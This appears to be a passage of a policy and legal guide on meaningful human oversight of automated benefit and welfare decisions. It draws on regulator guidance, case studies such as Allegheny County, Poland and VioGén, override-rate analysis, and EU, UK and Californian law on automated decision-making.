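If the agency refuses the warehouse worker's claim in January and audits the winter's decisions in June, she has already gone five months without the money. Whether the audit finds her claim even then depends on the agency's records. If the agency has kept the version of the instruction that the model used for each claim, it can find hers among the thousands it has decided since. If it has only the final letters, someone will have to reopen the files one by one.

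## What should the reviewer's job be?

The benefits agency can't write a useful job description for a reviewer until it knows what it wants the reviewer to do. If it advertises for someone to "provide human oversight of AI-supported decisions", an experienced caseworker might apply expecting to look for mistakes in files, a lawyer expecting to write the reasons for refusals, and a retired nurse expecting to talk to claimants. Any of them could be a good appointment, but they would be doing different jobs.

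### Nine reasons to appoint a person

Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles, each a reason for putting a person into an automated process. One person can fill several of them.

| Role | What the person does at the agency | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Finds the surgeon's letter that the model missed, and changes the refusal | The original file, time and knowledge of the rules |
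| Resilience | Stops the run when refusals double by lunchtime | A live count of outcomes and a stop button |
| Justificatory | Gives the claimant reasons for a refusal | The real grounds for the decision |
| Dignitary | Listens to the claimant and treats her as more than a file | Contact with her, and patience |
| Accountability | Answers for a wrong decision | Enough control to deserve the blame |
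| Stand-in | Shows the public that the agency has done something about automation | A job title |
| Friction | Slows the process down before somebody's payments stop | Permission to be slow |
| Warm body | Keeps a job in human hands | A salary |
| Interface | Helps claimants to use the system | Knowledge of how it works |

The agency can judge a corrector by how many of the model's mistakes she catches, but that is a poor measure of a reviewer in a dignitary role. A claimant who has described her pain to a person who listened may feel better treated even if the refusal stands. The agency would have to ask claimants how well they felt they were treated.

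A stand-in can do harm without making any mistakes. The southern reviewer, with his list of forty names and an "approve all" button, lets the agency say that a person approves every claim. Claimants who hear this will assume he is a corrector, and some may decide not to appeal.

### One caseworker, four jobs

Suppose the agency wants a corrector and allows 15 minutes for each claim. At 40 claims a day, two caseworkers share 600 minutes of review. The agency then decides that they should also phone everyone they are about to refuse and write a personal explanation. If they refuse 12 claims a day, and each refusal takes a 10-minute call and 5 minutes of writing, the new duties take 180 minutes. If the total time stays the same, that leaves 420 minutes for reading evidence, or 10.5 minutes per claim.

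After a newspaper story about a wrongful refusal, the managers announce that whoever signs a decision will answer for it. The announcement takes no time, but it may do more damage than the telephone calls. If a caseworker follows the model and is wrong, she can say that she relied on the agency's own system, but if she departs from it and is wrong, she has nobody to share the blame with. The EDPS lists the fear of being blamed alone among the reasons operators don't use their formal authority.

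Writing reasons can also make errors harder to find. A caseworker who has to defend a refusal in writing looks for evidence that supports it, and she will probably find some in a 64-page file. She would be more likely to find the surgeon's letter if she were looking for reasons to change the outcome.

Doing some of these jobs can help with others, though. On the phone, the warehouse worker might mention that she saw a surgeon in March, and the caseworker would then go back to the file. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives a similar example in its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (March 2025). An algorithm marks a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a reviewer notices that he had a dentist's appointment that day.

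So the agency shouldn't forbid its correctors to talk to claimants. A sensible division of work would have a caseworker read the evidence, telephone when something is missing, decide, and note her reasons as she goes. A colleague could then use those notes to explain refusals to claimants. A supervisor would watch the totals and have the power to stop the system, and a senior manager would answer for the model and its instruction. The Dutch regulator calls this kind of arrangement a "team in the loop" and recommends it where nobody can be expert in both the decisions and the algorithm. If a small office has only one person for everything, its managers should at least tell her which duty to drop on a busy day. Otherwise she will stop reading the file, because nobody sees her do it.

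After the workshops in which Faas and colleagues had people check an AI system's marking under time pressure, one of the participants' four main requirements was a clear understanding of their role, responsibilities and tasks. The EDPS describes what happened without this clarity in the Basque Country, where police and later judges have used a tool that scores the risk of severe violence by a partner. Many reportedly had too little training to interpret the scores and weren't sure how to use them in their decisions, and some followed them uncritically.

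### Four conditions for doing the job

Once the agency has decided that it wants a corrector, it can ask whether the reviewer can correct anything. According to Faas and colleagues' summary of *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024), a person overseeing a system is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

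Causal power is the ability to change what happens. A person can have it formally but lack it in practice. In another example from the Dutch draft, a manager receives an alert about an underperforming employee and immediately sees that the system has linked it to the wrong person, but nobody has shown him how to correct a record. The EDPS cites the algorithm that standardised English school grades in 2020, which gave about 40 per cent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The exams regulator had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

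Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a problem and deal with it. The southern reviewer has causal power, because he can untick any name on his list, but he lacks epistemic access, because he can't see the medical evidence. The northern reviewer has both causal power and epistemic access.

Self-control means being in charge of one's own actions, and people lack it when they are exhausted or drunk. At the agency, the most likely threat to it is exhaustion, for example when a reviewer reaches the fortieth file on a Friday afternoon.

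A reviewer with fitting intentions wants to do the job for the right reasons, which for the EDPS means trying to make the system's decisions fair and to protect people's rights. These intentions depend on the employer as well as the reviewer's character. In Robodebt, the Australian scheme that used averaged income to calculate welfare debts, staff could in theory override the system. The EDPS reports that many of them processed debt notices without proper review because targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. Hiring staff with better intentions would have changed little while those targets remained.

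In its report, the EDPS restates the four conditions but replaces self-control with "agency", which it explains as the ability to override the system when appropriate. This largely repeats the causal power condition and leaves out reviewer fatigue. The original version is more useful to an employer, because fatigue needs a different remedy from a missing override button.

The conditions are also stricter than they look. A caseworker may have the whole file and still lack epistemic access to the mistake in it. This could happen, for example, if the model's instruction misstates the rule on sitting and she has never seen the regulations. She needs access to whatever would expose the error, and no one can list all of that in advance.

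### What the regulators add

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, turns much of the EDPS's advice into yes-or-no questions that EU institutions can use to assess themselves. The EDPS did not design it as a test of legal compliance, but the benefits agency could use most of it as it stands.

To give reviewers causal power, the EDPS suggests writing the right to override into the job description and giving operators authority to halt the whole system, without risk of reprisal, if they suspect a general fault. A caseworker at the agency who notices her third odd refusal in a morning needs that authority, because if she can only correct those three, the system will process the rest of the day's claims with the same fault.

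To protect self-control, the EDPS proposes a maximum workload per shift, breaks after demanding decisions, rotation between tasks, and no other duties during review. For epistemic access, it wants operators to have a plain-language explanation of the system's logic or of the reasons for each decision, and training on the system's known failures. It also wants to see how operators decide without the system's help, which could show whether an agency's caseworkers, for example, have lost the knowledge they were hired for.

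The Dutch tool covers similar topics but focuses more on how the screen and the workplace influence people. In the draft, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that a red risk score can suggest guilt before the reviewer has read anything, and that an alphabetical list may expose people near the top to more scrutiny. It suggests asking whether reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm and whether they have more information than it does. It also notes that a reviewer who can answer only yes or no may have lost an option she had before the system was introduced, such as a solution tailored to the person.

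The regulator published the final version in July 2025. Its press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), presents the document as practical help for organisations. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the final text also covers monitoring, whose measures include override rates.

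Both regulators leave the numbers to the employer. The Dutch draft says there is no ideal amount of time, because it depends on the decision. That is true, but it lets an agency call almost any amount enough, so it is worth working out what a reviewer could do in the minutes she gets.

### Fifteen minutes or two

Reviewing 10,000 claims a year takes 2,500 hours at 15 minutes each, or about 333 hours at two minutes each. A caseworker doing seven hours a day for 250 days works 1,750 hours a year, so the longer review needs nearly one and a half people, before holidays and sick leave, while the shorter one needs one person for about one day a week.

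A caseworker can't finish the model's two-page summary in two minutes. It holds perhaps 900 words, which take nearly four minutes to read at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute. In two minutes, she can check the name, the proposed outcome and whether the number of pages processed matches the number received. If the software shows her that page 61 is missing, she may catch the error, but she can't catch one that requires her to read a letter. An agency that allows two minutes is employing her to make checks that a short program could make more reliably.

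With 15 minutes, she can read the summary, compare the list of documents with the hospital's own list, and open the three or four pages the outcome depends on. She may have five minutes left to think and write a reason. She still can't read the whole file, because 64 pages in 15 minutes leaves 14 seconds a page. If the summary omits the surgeon and the hospital's list doesn't mention him either, she will probably miss him.

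Reading every file properly would still take more than four people. Increasing the review time from two minutes to 15 per claim would be much cheaper. At 40 euros an hour, the extra time would cost about 87,000 euros a year, or less than nine euros a claim.

These are averages, so an agency can spend more time on some claims than on others. Spending eight minutes on each of 8,000 simple claims and 43 minutes on each of 2,000 difficult ones also takes 2,500 hours. Fixing every review at 15 minutes would waste time on the simple claims and leave too little for the difficult ones.

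A caseworker who must finish at least 24 claims a day has to rush when one of them is complicated. If 24 is instead the most she can be given, she can spend an hour on the warehouse worker's claim and leave three others for tomorrow. The EDPS asks for a maximum, while the Dutch regulator suggests checking whether the organisation has set a minimum.

### Three institutions with people in the loop

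Public bodies have been running arrangements of this kind for years, with very different results.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Call screeners decide whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from county records about the people involved. The highest scores lead to an investigation by default, and a screener who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval to override the default.

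De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a technical fault there that had miscalculated some of the model's inputs, so for a time screeners saw some scores that were too high or too low. The researchers worked out what the scores should have been and found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where departing from it required the supervisor's approval.

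The fault served as an unplanned test of whether screeners would follow wrong scores. Nobody had told them which scores to distrust, but they had information that the model lacked, above all the caller's account of what was happening to the child. A score counts as "wrong" here if it differs from what the model would have produced with correct inputs, so even a "correct" score may misjudge a child's danger. The screeners were less likely to follow wrong scores, but this doesn't show that they caught most of them.

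Poland's job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories, based on data such as age, education and work history. The category determined how much help a person could get. Advisers could change it, but according to the EDPS they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. The way the system presented its results made it hard to judge whether they suited the person. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared questions from higher authorities. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that advisers changed the category in 0.58 per cent of cases.

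Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner will be attacked again. An officer answers questions about the case, and the system calculates a risk level that guides how much protection she gets. Officers can raise that level but can't lower it. An external audit that the EDPS cites found that officers followed the system in 95 per cent of cases.

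The staff differed most in what they knew and what they could do with it. The American screener and the Spanish officer had both heard a direct account of the case, although the officer had already entered much of what she heard into the system through the questions. The Polish adviser also met the person, but couldn't easily see how the result related to her situation.

Time probably mattered as well. Polish advisers were overloaded, and making a change meant extra work on behalf of someone who would otherwise leave the desk. Screeners and police officers deal with possible emergencies, so they may not have had much time either, but a dangerous mistake would have been more obvious to them.

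All three groups had some authority to depart from the system, but each institution made some departures harder than others. Allegheny required approval to ignore the highest scores, which made it easier to be cautious about children. Spain went further and ruled out lowering the risk level. In Poland, the pressure was applied informally. An adviser had the right to change a category, but his manager didn't want him to use it, and an outsider couldn't have learned this from the written rules.

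The contrast between Allegheny and Poland suggests that asking for a justification doesn't by itself stop people from overriding a system. An Allegheny screener who had heard something alarming on the telephone could give her supervisor that reason, while a Polish adviser had no clear standard to appeal to. Evidence from three institutions in different countries with different tasks can't settle the matter, but the benefits agency could reasonably conclude that its caseworkers need good grounds for an override more than they need freedom from paperwork.

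### What an override rate can and cannot reveal

A careful reviewer and a careless one can have the same override rate, so the Spanish figure does not prove rubber-stamping. If the agency's model gets 500 of its 10,000 proposals wrong, a perfect reviewer overrides those 500 and agrees with the model 95 per cent of the time. A careless reviewer who reverses one proposal in twenty at random has the same agreement rate, but he catches only 25 of the errors and reverses 475 correct proposals, leaving 950 wrong decisions.

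If we know how often the system is wrong, the override rate sets an upper limit on the share of errors that reviewers catch. Every caught error is an override, so if reviewers override a share *o* of all cases and the system is wrong in a share *e*, they can catch at most *o*/*e* of the errors. If the Polish algorithm had put 5 per cent of people in the wrong category, advisers who changed 0.58 per cent could have corrected at most about 12 per cent of the mistakes. But the real error rate is unknown, and advisers might disagree about the right answer to a question like how much help a person needs.

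We can infer less about VioGén from the limit. Officers can't correct a level that is too high, so the 5 per cent doesn't measure how many such errors they noticed. They may also influence the result earlier, through their answers to the system's questions. An officer who thinks a woman is in grave danger might answer yes to a doubtful question, and the system would then return the level he already had in mind. His agreement would look like deference in the records.

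The EDPS says that the 95 per cent agreement may reflect trust in the tool but raises questions about how independent the officers' judgement is. It also warns that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly has a design problem and shouldn't go into use until it is fixed. So a high override rate can reflect alert reviewers, a bad model or reviewers who distrust a good one.

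To find out which, the agency has to know the right answer in some cases, as it does when it plants errors. Airports also use such tests to train people. Baggage-screening software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the operator whether she spotted or missed one. At the agency, a caseworker who approved a planted refusal could see a second later that it was a test and that the surgeon's letter is on page 61. She would learn from that message, but not from a quarterly score. The EDPS recommends such tests only where they won't affect the people whose cases are under review or make operators perform worse.

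A blind re-decision can also reveal mistakes that nobody thought to plant. The agency picks 200 closed claims at random and gives an experienced caseworker the original files without the model's proposals or the first decisions. At 45 minutes per claim, this takes her 150 hours, a little over four weeks.

Suppose she reaches the same outcome as the model in 174 claims and a different one in 26. A small panel then decides the 26 and finds that the model was right in 16 and wrong in 10. The agency can check what its ordinary reviewers did with those 10 when they saw the model's proposal. If they overrode eight, their usual agreement with the model is no cause for concern, but if they overrode only one, they are probably approving whatever they see. Ten cases are too few to estimate the catch rate precisely, but enough to tell these two situations apart.

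The test will miss any claim in which the model and the second caseworker make the same mistake. For instance, if both work from the wrong number of minutes, they will agree on the wrong result. That is a reason to give the second caseworker the regulations rather than the model's instruction.

The Dutch regulator's draft suggests two exercises that need fewer resources. In one, reviewers decide a few cases before the algorithm does, and the organisation compares the answers. The other is for systems that select people for closer examination, for example on suspicion of fraud. The organisation adds some randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select, so that reviewers can't assume everyone in the queue is there for a good reason. If reviewers find as many problems among the random cases as among the selected ones, either the algorithm or the review isn't working.

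The agency can also use its computer logs to see whether caseworkers check the evidence. If a caseworker typically signs after forty seconds without opening any documents, she isn't checking it, whatever her override rate. A file left open for a long time proves much less, because she may not have been reading it.

### Who takes the blame?

Even a well-designed job can leave the reviewer to take the blame for the system's failures. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the operator takes the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the system and the company behind it, even though the operator had only limited control over what the system did.

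Accidents in other industries fit this description. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators' actions uncovered the reactor core, which looked like human error. Crootof and colleagues point out that the instruments showed an open valve as closed, and that no instrument measured whether water covered the core. After two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators then found a design flaw in the automated flight controls, and regulators found that Boeing had misled them about that system, so the pilots' training material lacked adequate information about it.

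At the benefits agency, the southern reviewer would be the crumple zone. If a court asks who decided to refuse the warehouse worker, the agency can name him. On Elish's argument, adding his review has made the agency safer without helping the claimant.

People should be blamed for what they could control. Sometimes the person nearest the failure is partly responsible. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. Investigators found that her distraction kept her from acting in time and that Uber had done too little in its design to make sure she was watching, so it would be misleading either to clear her completely or to blame her alone.

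The agency could write down in advance who is responsible for what. A caseworker who had 15 minutes and the whole file would be responsible for not opening it. The policy team would be responsible for a wrong rule in the instruction, and the manager who cut reviews to two minutes would be responsible for mistakes nobody could catch in that time. The EDPS wants organisations to look for the root cause of a failure instead of a scapegoat. The Dutch regulator adds that reviewers who expect punishment for mistakes become reluctant to challenge the algorithm.

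An agency can ignore its own document, however, especially if the manager who cut the reviews also leads the inquiry. Some lawyers therefore want to change who is liable. *Humans Outside the Loop*, a law article on harm caused by AI products, proposes shifting liability from the people in the loop to those outside it, whose choices shape the product. This would give the people who can prevent a fault a reason to do so. The change needs legislation, and courts would still have to decide whether a particular refusal came from the supplier's model, the agency's instruction or a caseworker who didn't look.

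### Does the reviewer make a bad system respectable?

Ben Green's objection applies even if nobody blames the reviewer unfairly. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies give governments a reason to adopt faulty or controversial tools. An agency that would hesitate to let a doubtful model refuse claims by itself may feel free to use it once a caseworker signs the refusals.

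Green wants to move the burden from the individual to the institution. Before an agency uses an algorithm for a decision, it would have to justify doing so and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject it.

At the Dutch tax authority, people had been in the loop for years before anybody asked what they contributed, which illustrates why he distrusts the usual order of events. In its *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), attached to a letter of August 2025, the regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, counted more than 100 tools that select people or tax returns for attention. The oldest dated from the mid-1990s. The tax authority reported human involvement for over three quarters of the tools, and the regulator told it to establish whether that involvement was meaningful.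 Fewer than 10 per cent of the tools had a data protection impact assessment of the process, and only a very small number had been tested for bias.

The EDPS shares part of Green's concern. It warns against using human oversight as a safety net for defective systems and gives the example of Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. Its providers relied on oncologists to catch unsuitable recommendations, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge them. The EDPS also describes a proposal by the scholar Laux to build distrust into institutions. Organisations would have to justify their use of a system and publish tests of how well its overseers perform. Overseers would serve limited terms, and citizens could challenge the results in court.

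The strongest objection to Green comes from Allegheny County. The fault that distorted the scores arose in daily operation, so a public body examining the tool before approving it would not have seen it, but the screeners' judgement gave some protection. Institutions also fail at their own part of the work. Australian officials had legal warnings about Robodebt before it began and left them out of the proposal to ministers. An agency's lawyers can check the rule on sitting once for all 10,000 claimants, but somebody still has to find page 61.

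This reply supports keeping reviewers, but it doesn't refute Green's demand for evidence. The screeners justified their role by how they handled wrong scores, and anyone who wants to rely on a reviewer elsewhere should have to produce similar evidence. The benefits agency could run its planted-error test on closed claims before using the model on live ones, and publish the result along with the minimum score caseworkers must reach for it to continue. That minimum can't be lower than 38 per cent of errors caught, the rate at which the agency's review breaks even. If the caseworkers fall short, the agency should withdraw the model's proposed outcomes and give them more time with the files.

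## When does the law count a person as having taken part in the decision?

Data protection law in the EU, Britain and California places extra duties on an organisation when no person took a real part in a decision. The organisation may need a specific legal ground for deciding that way, and it usually has to give the individual a chance to have a person review the decision. Duties under the EU's AI Act depend instead on what a system is for, and they apply even if a caseworker signs off every decision.

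### A credit score sold as advice

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A benefits agency would normally need a law that authorises automated decisions and protects claimants. Article 22(4) adds a further restriction for health data.

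The word "solely" seems to give companies an easy way to avoid the rule. One company could calculate a score and sell it as information, and a person at another company could then refuse the applicant. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on this arrangement on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21, known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved.

SCHUFA scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores in general. It wouldn't disclose which items it had used or how it had weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that it only informed its customers, who made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined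 to act, so she went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

The Court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. SCHUFA clearly produced the score by automated means. The score also had a significant effect, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a consumer loan in almost every case where it was too low.

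The judges were also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. The woman couldn't have demanded this information from SCHUFA, and the bank couldn't have provided it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

The Court didn't say what percentage counts as "strongly". A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 people with low scores almost certainly draws strongly on the scores, but it's unclear whether a bank that refuses 60 does. As with the Spanish police, a high rate alone doesn't prove deference. Comparing people who have the same score but different evidence would reveal more. If the benefits agency refuses everyone who scores 38, whatever their surgeons have written, its caseworkers draw strongly on the score.

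The judgment applies most clearly when the agency buys ready-made scores from an outside company. If the agency runs the model itself, the claimant can ask the agency for an explanation, so the gap that concerned the Court doesn't arise in the same form. A court could still apply the broad reading of "decision", but it would probably look more closely at what the caseworker did.

### Where Article 22 stands now

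The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825m in August 2026, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Uber had automatically suspended drivers who had low customer ratings and drivers it suspected of fraud, and it permanently deactivated the accounts of those whose ratings stayed low. The fine was almost 2 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover for 2025, and Uber has appealed. The investigation followed complaints from 171 people, according to the National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*, and the authority found that no human had assessed the deactivations. The case therefore leaves open how much a human assessment would have had to involve.

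Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The new text would have turned the right into a permission with the same three conditions, and let a company rely on the contract exception even where a human could have taken the decision. In *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS, asked lawmakers to clarify the changes to make them "meaningful and legally sound".

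The member states seem to have dropped the proposed changes to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, reported in March that the changes appeared to be gone from a compromise text. The member states then agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's summary, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, lists the position's main changes to the GDPR without mentioning Article 22. Negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, and Parliament could revive the proposal. The existing Article 22 applies until lawmakers adopt an amendment.

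### What counts as meaningful in Britain

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which apply to decisions taken from 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Erskine-Fox describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they give the people affected certain protections. Article 22B keeps a stricter rule for special category data.

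Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using automated processing to evaluate a person's characteristics. Article 22D lets a government minister make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on which cases count as meaningful involvement. A future minister could therefore decide that some kinds of quick check are enough, or that they aren't.

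The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published its detailed interpretation as a draft on 31 March 2026 and closed the consultation on 29 May. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the ICO planned to issue final guidance that summer. It also reports that a separate code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027. A final version may have replaced the draft by now, so the details are worth checking before relying on them.

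According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the rules on automated decision-making (ADM) apply if a system makes a significant decision about a person without meaningful human involvement. A decision to approve or refuse a benefit is significant because it affects someone's legal rights. The rules therefore still apply to approvals if the agency lets the model grant claims automatically and sends only refusals to a caseworker.

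It is harder to say when a system makes a decision at all. The ICO excludes software that only applies a simple rule set by a person, such as a shop's rule about which payment cards to accept. But it does treat some analysis of personal information as part of a decision, including the kind the model does when it works out from medical letters how many minutes a claimant can sit. The agency may therefore not be able to rely on the exclusion, even though a short program then compares those minutes with the limit in the regulations. Robodebt is harder to classify. Its averaging rule was simple and officials had chosen it in advance, so an organisation could argue that the software decided nothing. The best reply would be that the system estimated each person's income, which is an evaluation.

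For human involvement to be meaningful, the ICO expects a person to review each decision about someone while she can still affect the outcome, and to have the discretion and authority to change it. She should understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and consider the data and factors behind the decision. The organisation should keep a record of her part in each decision. In one of the ICO's examples, an HR manager reviews the data from a clocking-in system before deciding whether to warn an employee about lateness.

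These criteria exclude much of the human work at the benefits agency.

| What the person does | Is it meaningful involvement under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Writes the model's instruction before any claim arrives | No, because she can't change the outcome of a particular claim |
| Scans the claimant's file into the system | No, if the system then decides |
| Checks during the run that all the records have loaded | Probably not by itself |
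| Reads the evidence and decides before the letter goes out | Yes, if she has the training and authority |
| Approves a list of forty names and outcomes | Almost certainly not |
| Rereads one file in twenty | Not for the other nineteen |
| Reconsiders a refusal after the claimant complains | No, this comes too late |

The ICO doesn't discuss a check on loaded records or an "approve all" button, so those two answers come from applying its criteria to the agency. Someone who confirms that 64 pages have arrived hasn't considered whether the claimant qualifies. The southern reviewer, who sees only names and proposed outcomes, can't take the medical evidence into account.

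The policy team doesn't count either, although its instruction affects all 10,000 claims. If writing the instruction were enough, every automated system would have a human in its decisions. A veto period adds human involvement only for the letters that a supervisor actually reads before they go out, and the rest are still solely automated decisions.

The Act requires less human involvement in decisions by the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. The southern reviewer has such an opportunity forty times a day, so under this test the decisions he reviews probably wouldn't count as entirely automated. For other organisations, having the opportunity isn't enough if nobody uses it.

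### A second look after the decision

If a decision is solely automated and significant, Article 22C requires the organisation to give the person information about the decision and let her put forward her point of view, obtain human intervention, and contest the outcome.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) warns organisations not to confuse human intervention with human involvement. Involvement happens while the organisation is making the decision and determines whether Article 22C applies. Intervention happens afterwards, when a person reviews an automated decision at the request of the individual affected. In the ICO's example, a bank's system sets credit limits automatically, and a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges it. The original decision is still automated even though the customer can challenge it.

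If the agency's system automatically refuses the warehouse worker's claim, the agency must explain the decision in her case, including which factors contributed to it, and can't just repeat its privacy notice. She can then send in her surgeon's letter. The reviewer should have all the data the system used and consider anything she adds. The agency can't substitute its own spot checks for this review, because she has to be able to start it herself.

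The agency must respond within one month, or within three if the request is complex. If the reviewer reverses the refusal after ten weeks, the worker has still spent ten weeks without the money.

The rights in Article 22C apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. If a caseworker read the file and decided, the claimant has to rely on whatever appeal the benefits system offers, which is reasonable. But if the review was nominal, the agency can still tell her that the decision wasn't automated, and she may be denied those rights even though nobody has read her evidence.

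### Employers who thought their tools only advised

Organisations may not know which kind of decision they are making. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO talked to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment. According to a summary of the resulting report on Inside Privacy, the law firm Covington's blog, many of the employers described their tools as support for human decisions. The ICO's evidence suggested, however, that there was often no meaningful human involvement, and that the tools themselves were producing decisions with significant effects on candidates.

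An employer could make this mistake in good faith. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, a tool ranks them, and a recruiter carefully reads the top 100 applications. She sees the tool as an aid because she makes every choice among those 100. But no person has considered the other 900, so for them the ranking was the decision. This is true even if she could have read further down the list.

An employer who mistakenly believes that a tool only advises sees no reason to tell candidates how to contest its decisions. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that the ICO found serious deficiencies in safeguards, risk assessments and transparency.

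The employers volunteered, and those willing to talk to a regulator may well be more careful than most, so the findings can't establish how common the problem is across the country. Recruitment also differs from the work of the benefits agency, which has to answer every claimant and can't stop reading after the first hundred.

### The AI Act regulates the system

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits. Under Article 14, a provider, usually the organisation that develops the system, must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an official online edition of the text, those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output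 correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The Act also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, particularly with systems that give information or recommendations to people who then decide. Lawmakers therefore didn't assume that an advisory system is safe just because a person makes the final decision.

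After someone presses the stop button, the system has to halt "in a safe state". This is easier to picture for a machine tool than for a benefits system. At the agency, a safe state could mean that no refusal letters are sent and that people who already receive a benefit keep receiving it.

Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each output, except for a two-person check for certain biometric systems. A system that sends forty letters a day under a capable supervisor who can stop it might satisfy Article 14, even though each letter sent unread would still be a solely automated decision under the GDPR. If caseworkers genuinely decide every claim, Article 22 of the GDPR probably doesn't apply, but the AI Act still does.

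In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission makes explicit that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", a point highlighted by Data Protection Report (2026), a law firm's blog. The classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do, and adding a reviewer doesn't change that purpose. The Commission published the draft on 19 May and invited comments until 23 June before adopting a final version. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

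The human role can still matter indirectly, because what people do can help to show that the system's own task is limited. Article 6(3) exempts an otherwise high-risk system if it performs only a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, or prepares material for an assessment. A system that detects patterns in earlier human decisions can also be exempt, as long as it isn't meant to replace or influence those decisions without proper human review. For instance, a tool that turns a recruiter's list of duties and qualifications into a job advertisement may be doing narrow procedural work, but a tool that works out the necessary qualifications itself is not.

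The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people. At the benefits agency, software that only sorts medical letters by date could probably qualify. The provider of a tool that summarises the letters might argue that the tool only does preparatory work for the caseworker's assessment. But if the summary also evaluates the claimant's health or fitness for work, that is probably profiling, which makes the tool high-risk whoever makes the final decision. A provider that relies on an exemption has to document its reasons and register the system.

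The agency might even be the provider. The European Commission points out that an organisation can take on a provider's obligations if it changes the intended purpose of a general AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. An agency that buys a general language model and instructs it to assess disability claims may have done that. It would then have to produce the technical documentation and build in the means of oversight instead of relying on the supplier.

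An amendment adopted in June 2026 postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as assessing benefit claims. For AI built into regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. Providers and deployers of older systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, so a benefits agency could run an existing system for several years before the Act's oversight rules applied to it.

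### California's three conditions

The California Privacy Protection Agency finished its regulations on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements for that use.

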